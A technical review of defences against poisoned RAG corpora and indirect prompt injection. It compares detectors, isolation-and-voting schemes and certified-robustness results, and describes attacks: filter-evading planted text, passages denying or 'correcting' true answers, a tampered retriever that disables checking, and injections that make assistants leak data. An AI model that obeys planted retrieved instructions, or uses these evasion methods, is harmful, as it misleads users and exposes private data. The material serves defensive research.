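TRACE, the detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for an answer that several passages promote. For each passage, it measures how much a small change to each word's embedding would alter the probability that the generator begins "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps the most influential words, excluding common words and those in the question. If the same word or phrase is influential in at least four passages, TRACE checks its influence a second time and raises an alarm if it recurs in at least three.

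The alarm applies to the whole set of retrieved passages, so the false-positive rate here is the share of unattacked questions that trigger it. The test used three generators and three datasets, with five planted passages for each attacked question.

| k | Attacks detected | False alarms | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.1% | 13.2% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 58.3% | 10.1 |
| 20 | 99.4% | 84.8% | 50.0 |

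False alarms rise with the number of passages because the required count stays fixed at four. Suppose a harmless word has a 20 per cent chance of being influential in any one genuine passage, independently of the others. The chance that it is influential in at least four is 0.7 per cent with five passages, 12 per cent with ten and 59 per cent with twenty. A real set of passages contains many such words.

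If the requirement scales with k, the detector can miss attacks instead. Four out of five becomes sixteen out of twenty, which five planted passages cannot reach. An operator who raises k to dilute an attack therefore has to recalibrate the detector and accept either more false alarms or more missed attacks.

TRACE is also weak against small attacks. With one planted passage among five, it flagged 10.0 per cent of questions, fewer than without an attack. Requiring only two passages to agree raised this to 68.4 per cent, but TRACE identified the attacker's answer in only 7.6 per cent of cases, so something else probably triggered most of the flags.

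Honest passages that agree with each other look much like an attack, so a filter can flag them by mistake. On 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39.2 per cent. This is a problem because having several good sources on a subject is otherwise one of the best protections against planted text.

Even a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent is high when attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, TRACE at k = 5 raises about 132 false alarms per 1,000 questions and has an 88 per cent chance of detecting the attack, so roughly one alarm in 150 is real. The paper recommends TRACE for a first screening, not for blocking answers automatically.

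### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker could make the deletions and add the padding described above without knowledge of any particular filter. Mohanty and colleagues tested their three-stage defence, TriShieldRAG, against an attacker who had read its description. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Undefended | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original PoisonedRAG text | 79 | 1 |
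| Natural Questions, adapted text | 56 | 62 |
| HotpotQA, adapted text | 86 | 85 |

The adaptation kept the false text and changed only the formatting, leaving out the copied question and giving each document a plausible title. All 500 test documents then passed the first stage, which screens documents one by one. The ranking and the vote that follow made no useful difference, so the first stage had evidently provided most of the protection.

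These two later stages fail together because they depend on the same retrieved text. Once planted passages rank highest, all three voting models receive them. When every passage was planted, the models gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time, and it was almost always the attacker's. Using models from three companies doesn't make their errors independent if they all receive the same false evidence.

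Without any defence, the text adapted to evade the filter succeeded on 56 per cent of the Natural Questions targets, down from 79, probably because the retriever found fewer of the documents. A filter that forces attackers to give up the copied question therefore makes the attack less effective even when they get past it.

ShieldRAG lost much less against an informed attacker. Wei and colleagues designed it to use the first search only to find possible answers. It discards retrieved passages whose wording overlaps too little or too much with the question, and drafts a separate answer from each remaining passage. It then searches again for evidence on each draft answer, excluding the passages that produced the drafts. Finally, the model removes unsupported claims from the new evidence and answers using what is left and a statement of what it already knows.

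The attacker in their test knew the retriever and the overlap limits. GPT-4o rewrote the planted passages and received the overlap score after each attempt. With five planted passages per question, 100 HotpotQA questions and Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, ten attempts per question had these effects:

| | Before rewriting | After up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passages that pass the first filter, per question | 1.07 | 2.27 |
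| Questions with planted text in the second search | 56% | 65% |
| Attack success | 20% | 27% |
| Correct answers | 56% | 51% |

The loss is smaller partly because ShieldRAG depends less on its filter. Wei and colleagues removed one component at a time on Natural Questions, again with five planted passages. Without the overlap filter, attack success rose from 5 to 12 per cent. It rose to 22 per cent when the system drafted one joint answer instead of several, and to 19 per cent when the second search could return the first passages again. An attacker who defeats the filter still has to get past the separate drafts and the second search, which looks for text that the attacker may not have planted.

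But the attack on ShieldRAG was less complete. TriShieldRAG's attacker got every document past the first stage, whereas fewer than half of the planted passages passed ShieldRAG's filter, even after ten attempts. The attacker didn't try to defeat the second search directly.

The model's memory also contributes. Llama-3.1-8B answered 56 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly without retrieval, the same share as ShieldRAG under the unadapted attack. At that level of attack, ShieldRAG mostly avoided harm from retrieval but gained little from it. For questions about a company's internal files, which the model has not memorised, ShieldRAG would have to rely on the second search alone, and it could no longer use any honest passages that had gone into the draft answers.

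ShieldRAG takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as ordinary RAG and calls the generator an average of nine times per question. Wei and colleagues did not test it against two stronger attackers: one who can see the final answers and adjust the planted text, and one who plants separate passages for the first and second searches.

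## Answering from passages separately and combining the answers

A filter can remove only the planted passages it detects. Another group of defences is designed for cases where some get through, and limits how far each one can change the answer.

In an ordinary prompt, the generator processes all the passages as one text, so nothing limits the influence of a single passage. An attacker can use one passage to claim that the others are outdated, as in some single-passage attacks, or to instruct the model to ignore them. If the model instead answers from each passage in a separate prompt, a planted passage can affect only the answer based on it. With one planted passage among ten, the other nine answers stay the same, however persuasive the planted text is. The system then has to combine the ten answers without giving the false one a new way to influence the result.

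### Counting keywords

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, since revised) introduced the first such defence with a formal guarantee. Its system, RobustRAG, divides the k retrieved passages into groups of ω consecutively ranked passages, where ω is normally 1. The model answers from each group separately and replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant, and RobustRAG discards those replies.

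A majority vote over the remaining replies works for multiple-choice questions. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different votes. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each reply, mainly names, nouns, numbers and descriptive words. A keyword counts once per reply, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. RobustRAG keeps the keywords whose count reaches

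μ = min(α · n, β)

where n is the number of replies other than "I don't know". For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. The model then receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without any passages, and writes the final answer.

Suppose all ten passages produce a reply, so μ is 2. "Everest" appears in seven of the nine honest replies, "Himalayas" in three, and "Nepal" and "Tibet" in one each. The planted passage can't remove the first two keywords. It can raise "Nepal", "Tibet" or both to the threshold, but a new word such as "Fuji" gets a count of only 1 and is discarded. The attacker can therefore produce only four sets of keywords. If the model answers correctly from all four, no single planted passage can make it answer incorrectly.

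This protection depends on having enough replies. With five or fewer, μ is at most 1, so a word found only in the planted passage is kept. The published procedure for listing the possible keyword sets considers only words from replies based on genuine passages, so it would miss this case unless the program checks for it separately.

### Adding up next-token probabilities

RobustRAG's second method combines the passages as the model writes. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, RobustRAG writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose without any passages.

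A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one planted passage can change the gap by at most 1. If the nine honest passages give "Everest" a total of 6.2 and "Fuji" 0.9, the attacker can narrow the gap from 5.3 to no less than 4.3. Xiang and colleagues set η = 0 for short answers and also tried η = 4 for biographies. At η = 4, an attacker with one planted passage can sometimes force the model back to its closed-book token but can never insert a token of their own.

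This method preserves more of a long answer than keywords do, but it needs the model's probabilities at every step. The researchers left it out of their GPT-3.5 tests because each token would have required separate API calls.

### What certified accuracy means

Let M(r, a) be the score of response r when the correct answer is a. A system has robustness τ on a question if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that an attacker can cause with k′ planted passages

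The attacker may know the whole system, including the question, and may put any text at any rank. For questions with a right or wrong answer, M is 1 or 0, and certified accuracy is the share of questions for which τ is 1. Testing attacks cannot prove that τ is 1, because there are infinitely many texts to try. Isolation makes a proof possible because it leaves only a limited set of outcomes to check.

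In the voting version with k = 10, one planted passage pushes the lowest-ranked honest one out of the top ten, leaving nine honest replies. The attacker does best by adding a vote to the strongest wrong answer, so the correct answer is safe if it leads by more than one vote among the honest replies.

| Honest votes (correct–wrong) | Honest abstentions | Lead | After the planted vote | Certified |
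|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 0 | 9 | 9–1 | Yes |
| 6–3 | 0 | 3 | 6–4 | Yes |
| 5–4 | 0 | 1 | 5–5 | No |
| 4–2 | 3 | 2 | 4–3 | Yes |
| 2–0 | 7 | 2 | 2–1 | Yes |
| 1–0 | 8 | 1 | 1–1 | No |

Two correct replies are enough if the model abstains on the other seven passages, but one is not. With k′ planted passages, the lead must exceed k′.

An attacker who tampers with a cache can also overwrite a passage that supported the correct answer. Against such an attacker, certified accuracy on one multiple-choice test fell from 71 to 59 per cent.

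The calculation requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so an operator can run it only on test questions. Certified accuracy measures the system's performance on that test set, and a user can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is safe.

### RobustRAG's results

The table gives results for Mistral-7B with ten passages. In the certified column, one of the ten is planted. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about the news, and each test used 100 questions.

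| Questions | Way of combining | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, free text | Keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, free text | Probabilities | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions | Probabilities | 62% | 29% |

Ordinary RAG scored 69 per cent on the free-text RealtimeQA questions without an attack, so counting keywords did not lower accuracy in that case. The large gap between multiple choice and free text suggests that much of the guarantee is lost in matching differently worded answers.

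When certified accuracy is 38 per cent, attacks on the other 62 per cent of questions haven't been proved impossible, but they may still fail. In tests with real attacks, RobustRAG did much better than its guarantee. Xiang and colleagues summarise the effect as a fall in attack success from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. The 90 per cent figure comes from planted instructions, mostly against Llama 2. For Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, planted instructions succeeded on 66 per cent of questions and planted falsehoods on 80 per cent, and keyword counting reduced both to 15 per cent.

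Accuracy under those two attacks was 72 per cent, slightly higher than without an attack. Some of the remaining 15 per cent may therefore be answers that would have contained the attacker's string anyway, but the study does not report how often answers contain that string without an attack.

### Number of passages, group size and planted passages

Increasing k has fewer drawbacks when the model answers from each passage separately than when all the passages share one prompt. A passage without the answer usually leads the model to abstain, and it can't distract the model from the other passages. When Xiang and colleagues raised k from 2 to 20, both clean and certified accuracy improved, though the gains were smaller beyond 10. Because the prompts are short, RobustRAG took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

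Larger groups give the model more evidence for each reply but leave fewer replies to outvote a false one. The next table shows how many groups contain no planted text when k is 10 and each planted passage lands in a different group where possible. Voting can provide a guarantee only if the clean groups outnumber the affected ones, and even then the clean groups may all have to agree.

| Group size ω | Groups | Clean groups, 1 planted | Clean groups, 2 planted | Clean groups, 3 planted | Most planted passages a guarantee can cover |
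|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B had lost seven points of clean accuracy with the probability method. Putting passages in groups of three removed that loss but weakened the guarantee. An inserted passage also shifts the ones below it, which can move unmanipulated passages into different groups, so the proof has to cover every possible position of the inserted passage.

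The number of planted passages, k′, is an assumption that nobody can verify on a live system. Certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed above 50 per cent with three planted passages out of ten, but nothing could be certified with five.

### Too few useful passages

The table counts every honest passage as a correct vote, which is rarely accurate. Xiang and colleagues distinguish useful honest passages from merely harmless ones, and argue that a robust answer is possible only if the useful passages outnumber the planted ones. Otherwise, even a careful human reader with no other knowledge would have to accept the attacker's answer.

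Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, measured the share of passages from Google Search that contained the correct answer word for word. The average was 26 per cent for RealtimeQA, 31 per cent for Natural Questions and 19 per cent for TriviaQA. At these rates, about two or three passages in ten contain the answer, so two planted passages that agree with each other could match or outvote them on many questions. The true share of passages that give the answer is probably somewhat higher, because the count misses paraphrases.

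Separate answers also fail when no single passage is enough. Suppose a user asks where the author of a novel was born. One passage names the author and another gives the author's birthplace. A model that reads each passage alone would answer "I don't know" both times, although the two together answer the question. Grouping helps only if both passages fall into the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each, but they did not test this.

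Long answers also get worse, because they draw details from many passages. When Mistral-7B wrote biographies, a judging model scored ordinary RAG at 78.4 out of 100 and RobustRAG with keywords at 64.8.

### Contradiction and rank

ReliabilityRAG uses the separate answers only to choose passages, then gives the model the chosen ones together. After discarding "I don't know" replies, it runs a smaller model on every pair of answers to estimate whether they contradict each other. It then looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages. In an example with five passages, both {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are consistent, so it chooses {1, 2, 3}.

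The table compares the two defences, both using GPT-4o-mini and ten passages. One passage, ranked either first or tenth, contains a planted instruction. The figures are accuracy in per cent for Natural Questions and a judge's score out of 100 for biographies.

| System and task | No attack | Planted first | Planted tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
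| Natural Questions, RobustRAG with keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG with keywords | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Reading the passages together preserves the quality of the biographies, but a planted passage that gets into the consistent set can influence the output as much as it could in an ordinary prompt.

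The formal guarantee concerns the choice of passages. Shen and colleagues prove that the largest consistent set is very likely to contain no planted passage if at most a fifth of the passages are planted, k is large enough and the contradiction model makes few errors. For ten passages with two planted, the proof requires the model to wrongly mark honest answers as contradictory in at most about 6 per cent of cases, and this limit falls as k grows. The model they use mislabels about 9 per cent of pairs on a standard test, though that figure isn't directly comparable. The proof also assumes that the errors are independent, but an attacker who finds wording that hides a contradiction with one honest answer will probably hide contradictions with the others too.

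With 50 passages, checking every set would take too long, so a second version draws 20 random pairs, answers from each pair and compares the answers. The chance of drawing a passage falls by a tenth with each step down the ranking. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, a planted instruction succeeded about 22 per cent of the time when it was in the first-ranked passage and 1 per cent when it was in the 50th. In the first-ranked passage, it succeeded more often than it did against RobustRAG.

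The sampled version held up better than RobustRAG when Shen and colleagues corrupted the last 20 of 50 passages, but with these weights those 20 account for less than 4 per cent of the draws. Four passages planted at the top would account for about 35 per cent, and more than half of the pairs would be expected to contain at least one of them.

Trusting rank is reasonable for web search, where companies have spent decades fighting ranking manipulation. In a private store that ranks by similarity alone, an attacker can get a passage to the top by making it imitate the question. Xiang and colleagues deliberately don't treat rank as reliable.

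### Combining embeddings

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the passages before the model writes its answer. It retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It joins the three embeddings in each set into one long vector, which represents the set as a point in space. It then finds the point around which the smallest ball contains more than half of all the points, and selects the corresponding set. The model receives a weighted average of that set's three embeddings instead of the text.

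This approach relies on most sets containing no planted passages. Eight passages form 56 sets of three. If one passage is planted, 35 of those sets avoid it, but if two are planted, only 20 sets avoid both, which is less than a majority. With larger sets, fewer planted passages are needed to break the majority, because each set is more likely to include one.

The bound limits the angle by which planted passages can move the centre of the ball. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions with one PoisonedRAG passage, it averages 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. For Vicuna-7B, some averages exceed 90 degrees, so the centre could end up at a right angle to where it started. A small bound would show that the retrieved content had changed little, but the answer could still be wrong, since a small shift can change a name or a date and the other passages may contain errors.

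The bound also doesn't guarantee that the winning set is clean. To guarantee that, Tan and colleagues have to assume that clean sets lie close together and that every set with planted text lies clearly outside them. They write in their description of the attacker that the method needs no strict separation of this kind, but in the appendix they call it necessary.

In practice the method blocked most attacks. These are its results with Mistral-7B, eight passages and one PoisonedRAG passage, in per cent:

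| System | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, attack success | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 26 | 46 | 17 | 48 |
| RobustRAG with keywords | 66 | 9 | 56 | 24 |
| PRA-RAG | 62 | 1 | 37 | 3 |

On HotpotQA, PRA-RAG almost never gave the attacker's answer, but it gave the correct one far less often than RobustRAG did. The proof for PRA-RAG requires a majority of clean sets. Tan and colleagues still measured attack success of at most 3 per cent when four of the twenty passages were planted and this condition no longer held. In that case, the protection has only been shown in experiments against known attacks, and a new attack could defeat it.

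### Keeping the raw text from the answering model

In RobustRAG, the model still reads raw passages when it answers from each group. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from answering. One model reduces the passages to short factual claims, each labelled with its source. An auditor compares the claims, a gate checks whether enough evidence remains, and a final model writes the answer from the approved claims alone. Instructions and rhetoric in the passages therefore don't reach the final model directly, though false claims can still reach it.

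The auditor has to catch such claims. It scores each by

risk = I · (1 − S)

where I measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects claims with a risk above 0.65 and approves those at 0.45 or below. A claim with I = 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. If half of the related claims agree, it scores 0.45 and passes. An attacker can supply that agreement by planting more passages, and when Yu and colleagues tried this, 70.3 per cent of the false claims passed the audit.

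Across five datasets with about 50 questions each, the attack success rate averaged 2.1 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent without a defence and 14.3 per cent with RobustRAG. In a larger test with 100 newly drawn questions from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the rate was higher, at 26.5 per cent, even though the auditor now also judged whether claims were plausible. It was 46.9 per cent without the plausibility check and 65.3 per cent without any defence. Yu and colleagues consider the larger test more reliable for SciFact.

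The system also often declines to answer. It answered 60 per cent of questions when there was no attack, and only 40 per cent on HotpotQA, where, like RobustRAG, it has difficulty with facts spread over several passages. When it did answer, it was correct more often than ordinary RAG, but because of its refusals it answered about 49 per cent of all questions correctly, against 53 per cent for ordinary RAG.

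### Independent passages and independent models

A panel of models that discuss or vote on an answer differs from these defences because every member reads the same passages. One planted passage can therefore mislead them all, as happened to TriShieldRAG's three voting models.

Suppose each of three models accepts a false passage with probability p, independently of the others. The majority accepts it with probability

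3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 0.3, the panel accepts the falsehood 22 per cent of the time, so voting helps. If p is 0.9, it does so 97 per cent of the time, so voting makes things worse. Real models also tend to find the same texts convincing, which reduces the benefit when p is 0.3. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, a debating panel lowered average attack success from 27.5 to 16.8 per cent, a smaller reduction than separating the passages achieved.

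When models answer from each passage separately, the limit doesn't depend on p. One planted passage among ten gets one vote, even if every model that reads it gives the planted answer. The limit is the same when one model writes all ten replies, but that model's own misconceptions can then appear in several of them.

The passages may not be independent either. Ten websites that copy one agency report count as ten votes for its claims, and an attacker who publishes the same falsehood on four sites gets four votes. An operator could allow only one vote per publisher. The attacker would then need to control several publishers, but the limit would also discard useful passages from a good source.

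## Instructions and persuasion in retrieved text

Having the model answer from each passage separately limits the influence of any one passage, but most systems let the model read them all together. Many also let it reason in steps or search several times before it answers. These steps could help the model notice a manipulation, or they could extend its effect. The outcome depends partly on what the model must do for the planted text to work.

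### A false fact, a command and a correction

Suppose a user asks how many episodes the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23, and an attacker wants the model to say 24. A planted passage can state the false number, order the model to output 24, or present 23 as a known mistake and explain how the mistake arose.

| Planted text | What the attacker needs from the model | What can counter it |
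|---|---|---|
| False fact | Accepting the claim as evidence | Accurate passages, or firm knowledge of the answer |
| Instruction | Obeying text that did not come from the user | Training or software that stops the model from obeying retrieved text |
| Argument against the model's memory | Giving up an answer it already has | Independent evidence for that answer |

Training a model to ignore commands in documents does not teach it to reject corrections, because a correction contains no command. Honest sources also publish corrections when a widely repeated figure is wrong, so a model that dismissed them all would lose much of the benefit of retrieval. A passage can also combine these forms, for example by ordering the model not to check its memory and then making a false claim.

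### From web pages to a workplace assistant

Greshake and co-authors named indirect prompt injection in 2023, when they showed that text on a web page could take control of an assistant that read it. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, notes that such text can also appear in documents, support tickets and the output of an agent's software tools.

The best-known case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, EchoLeak showed that an injected instruction could extract data without any action by the user. The harm here is a data leak rather than a wrong answer. This kind of assistant reads text from strangers and can also read private files, so an instruction in that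 text can direct what the assistant does with the files.

Browsers with built-in assistants have a similar weakness, since they read any page the user visits and can act in the user's accounts. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, June 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got several of these browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails. This case and EchoLeak show that attacks are possible in real products, but not how often they succeed.

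### Injection rates in 2026

Developers publish attack success rates from their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table covers only indirect attacks and combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with press reports of other cards: TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and an earlier VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.6.

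| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own tests | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tests by Gray Swan, a security company | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tests by Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
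| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | Average per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | Average per attempt | 0.5% |

The tests use different attacks and settings, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. It shows a clear improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, both on OpenAI's own attacks and on 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system's instructions, now succeed less often than indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of the direct attacks, and GPT-6 Astra on 0.01 per cent.

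The number of attempts matters a great deal. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 8.6 per cent, close to GPT-6 Astra's result in the Gray Swan tests. Real attempts are not independent, however. At a success rate of 17.8 per cent per attempt, 20 independent attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 would almost always include a success, yet about a fifth of the cases withstood all 200 attempts. Some situations seem to be safe against a whole set of attacks, while others fail quickly. In a constrained coding environment, the same model without safeguards resisted all 200 attempts.

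An attacker who plants one page gets another attempt each time an assistant retrieves it, although repeating the same text in the same situation adds less to the chance of success than trying a new version would. Even a low success rate per attempt can therefore matter if many assistants read the page.

The most recent results don't suggest that any developer has eliminated the problem. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Both companies have an interest in the results they report, PromptArmor in finding successful attacks and Anthropic in showing low rates.

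These tests mostly count harmful actions, such as stealing data, deleting files or making unauthorised payments. A model that refuses a web page's instructions to do any of these can still repeat a false statement from the same page.

### A passage that disputes the model's memory

Attackers had usually avoided mentioning the correct answer, presumably because it might lead the model to answer from its training. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) instead planted a single passage that names the correct answer, gives a reason to reject it and offers a false one. CorruptRAG, described earlier, is similar, but it presents the correct answer as formerly true, while DenialRAG presents it as a misconception.

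The experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets, all of which the system answered correctly without an attack. The retriever selected five passages, and the attacker could plant one passage of up to 100 words. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Natural Questions without a defence.

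| Planted passage | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 68 | 33 | 55 | 46 | 49 |
| Adds invented authorities (AuthChain) | 87 | 51 | 60 | 38 | 48 |
| Denies the correct answer (DenialRAG) | 89 | 55 | 69 | 44 | 60 |
| Calls the correct answer outdated (CorruptRAG) | 77 | 44 | 82 | 76 | 60 |
| Direct instruction | 50 | 41 | 92 | 54 | 34 |

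Newer models were not consistently harder to mislead. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer more often than the older GPT-4o under all five attacks, and the direct instruction worked on it in 92 per cent of cases. These results are compatible with the low rates in the system cards, which measure how often the model does something harmful that the user did not request. Here, the user has asked the question and the planted text supplies an answer.

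For GPT-5.5, denying the correct answer and just stating the false one had success rates within two points of each other on all three datasets. Calling the correct answer outdated raised success by 30 points or more on each. A plausible explanation is that a strong model can check a denial against what it learned in training, but can't check a claim that the fact has changed since then. Correcting outdated knowledge is one of the main reasons for using retrieval, so a defence can't simply tell the model to reject updates.

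Zhurekbay and colleagues removed or changed one part of the passage at a time and tested the effect on four models. Removing the denial lowered average success by 20.5 points on Natural Questions, to 58.5 per cent, and by about 13 points on HotpotQA and 18 on MS MARCO. Reducing the explanation to a one-sentence denial lowered it by only about three points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and seven on MS MARCO. A passage that mentioned a correction without naming the correct answer did worse than this one-sentence denial. The denial therefore seems to work best when it targets the specific answer the model would otherwise give. GPT-5.5 was not among the four models, so these averages do not conflict with its result.

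### Five defences against the denial

The researchers then tested DenialRAG against five defences. Paraphrase rewords the user's question before the search. InstructRAG tells the model to examine the passages critically, and AstuteRAG asks it to reconcile them with its own knowledge. The other two are TrustRAG, which filters passages, and RobustRAG, which answers from them separately. These are the success rates on Natural Questions, in per cent:

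| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 88 | 84 | 79 | 69 | 60 |
| Paraphrase | 78 | 72 | 76 | 64 | 55 | 52 |
| InstructRAG | 86 | 81 | 46 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| TrustRAG | 53 | 50 | 48 | 41 | 36 | 26 |
| RobustRAG | 17 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| AstuteRAG | 77 | 52 | 33 | 68 | 8 | 62 |

The two defences that rely on the model's own judgement vary widely in effectiveness between models. The critical instruction hardly helped the two small models but cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5-mini from 79 to 18 per cent. AstuteRAG nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.2 but did little for GPT-5-mini and nothing for DeepSeek. A prompt that protects one model may therefore not protect its replacement.

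RobustRAG was the most consistent, which fits its design, because a planted passage can't affect how the model reads passages in other prompts. Attack success rates under RobustRAG were higher on HotpotQA, between 10 and 42 per cent for DenialRAG, but some of these successes may not be due to the attack. With Mistral-7B, the rates for all five attacks were between 34 and 39 per cent under RobustRAG, compared with 57 to 94 per cent without it. Some HotpotQA questions ask the model to choose between two named things, so an answer can mention the wrong one even without planted text.

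The comparison measures only attack success, so it doesn't show how many correct answers each defence prevents. It also leaves out an easy search for copied questions, like the crude detector that Kumar and Sahaym used. This search would probably find most DenialRAG documents, because every one begins with the target question.

### A retriever that disables the checking

Critical instructions also made older attacks less successful. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on Qwen-Max, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1. When the prompt asked only for a short answer, the attacks succeeded 82.3 per cent of the time on average. When it also told the model to check the passages for false information and use its knowledge of the world, the rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The researchers call this ability to resist false passages self-correction, and argue that attack studies with simpler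 prompts overstate the danger to real systems.

An attacker might try to plant an instruction that turns the checking off. This is difficult if the retriever is intact, because such an instruction has little in common with the user's question and would rank too low to reach the prompt. Adding text to raise its rank tends to make it look unnatural, so the model may treat it as suspicious.

Dai and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker had tampered with the retriever. Many operators download encoders from public platforms without verifying them, and an attacker could distribute an altered copy there. For questions the attacker has chosen, the altered retriever returns the attacker's instructions together with the false passages. For other questions, it behaves almost like the original, differing by less than 1 per cent on a standard retrieval benchmark.

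With this retriever, attack success exceeded 90 per cent across a range of protective prompts. The older attacks averaged 20.6 per cent under the same conditions. DeepSeek R1 and QwQ, which are trained to reason at length before answering, were as vulnerable as the rest, with attack success rates of 94.75 and 93 per cent. A model's ability to check a passage therefore gives little protection if an attacker can also control the instructions it receives.

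This attacker is much more powerful than one who can only add a document to the corpus, so the 90 per cent figure does not apply to an ordinary web page. But an operator still has to know where the retriever came from. Measuring search quality would not reveal the change, and the anomaly detectors that Dai and colleagues tried also failed to detect the attack. Comparing the downloaded file with the original developer's copy should reveal tampering by a third party, if the original is sound.

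### Whether reasoning protects

Reasoning could help if the model used it to compare a passage with other evidence, but it could also just produce a longer justification for the planted answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) using the GRAB-RAG benchmark, which pairs each question with different sets of five passages. In the misleading set, one passage supports a wrong answer and the other four contain no answer, so the model should abstain.

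When none of the passages contained an answer, models allowed to abstain almost always did. The next table shows how often they answered when one passage was misleading and when all five were accurate. In the last two methods, the model also answers each question closed-book.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with accurate passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
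| Abstain if the information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Same, after reasoning step by step | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from the closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning, known as chain-of-thought, lowered the answer rate by an average of 3.8 points. The entire drop came from Phi-4-mini, which also abstained more often than the other models when the passages were accurate. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.3 per cent of the misleading questions with or without the reasoning step.

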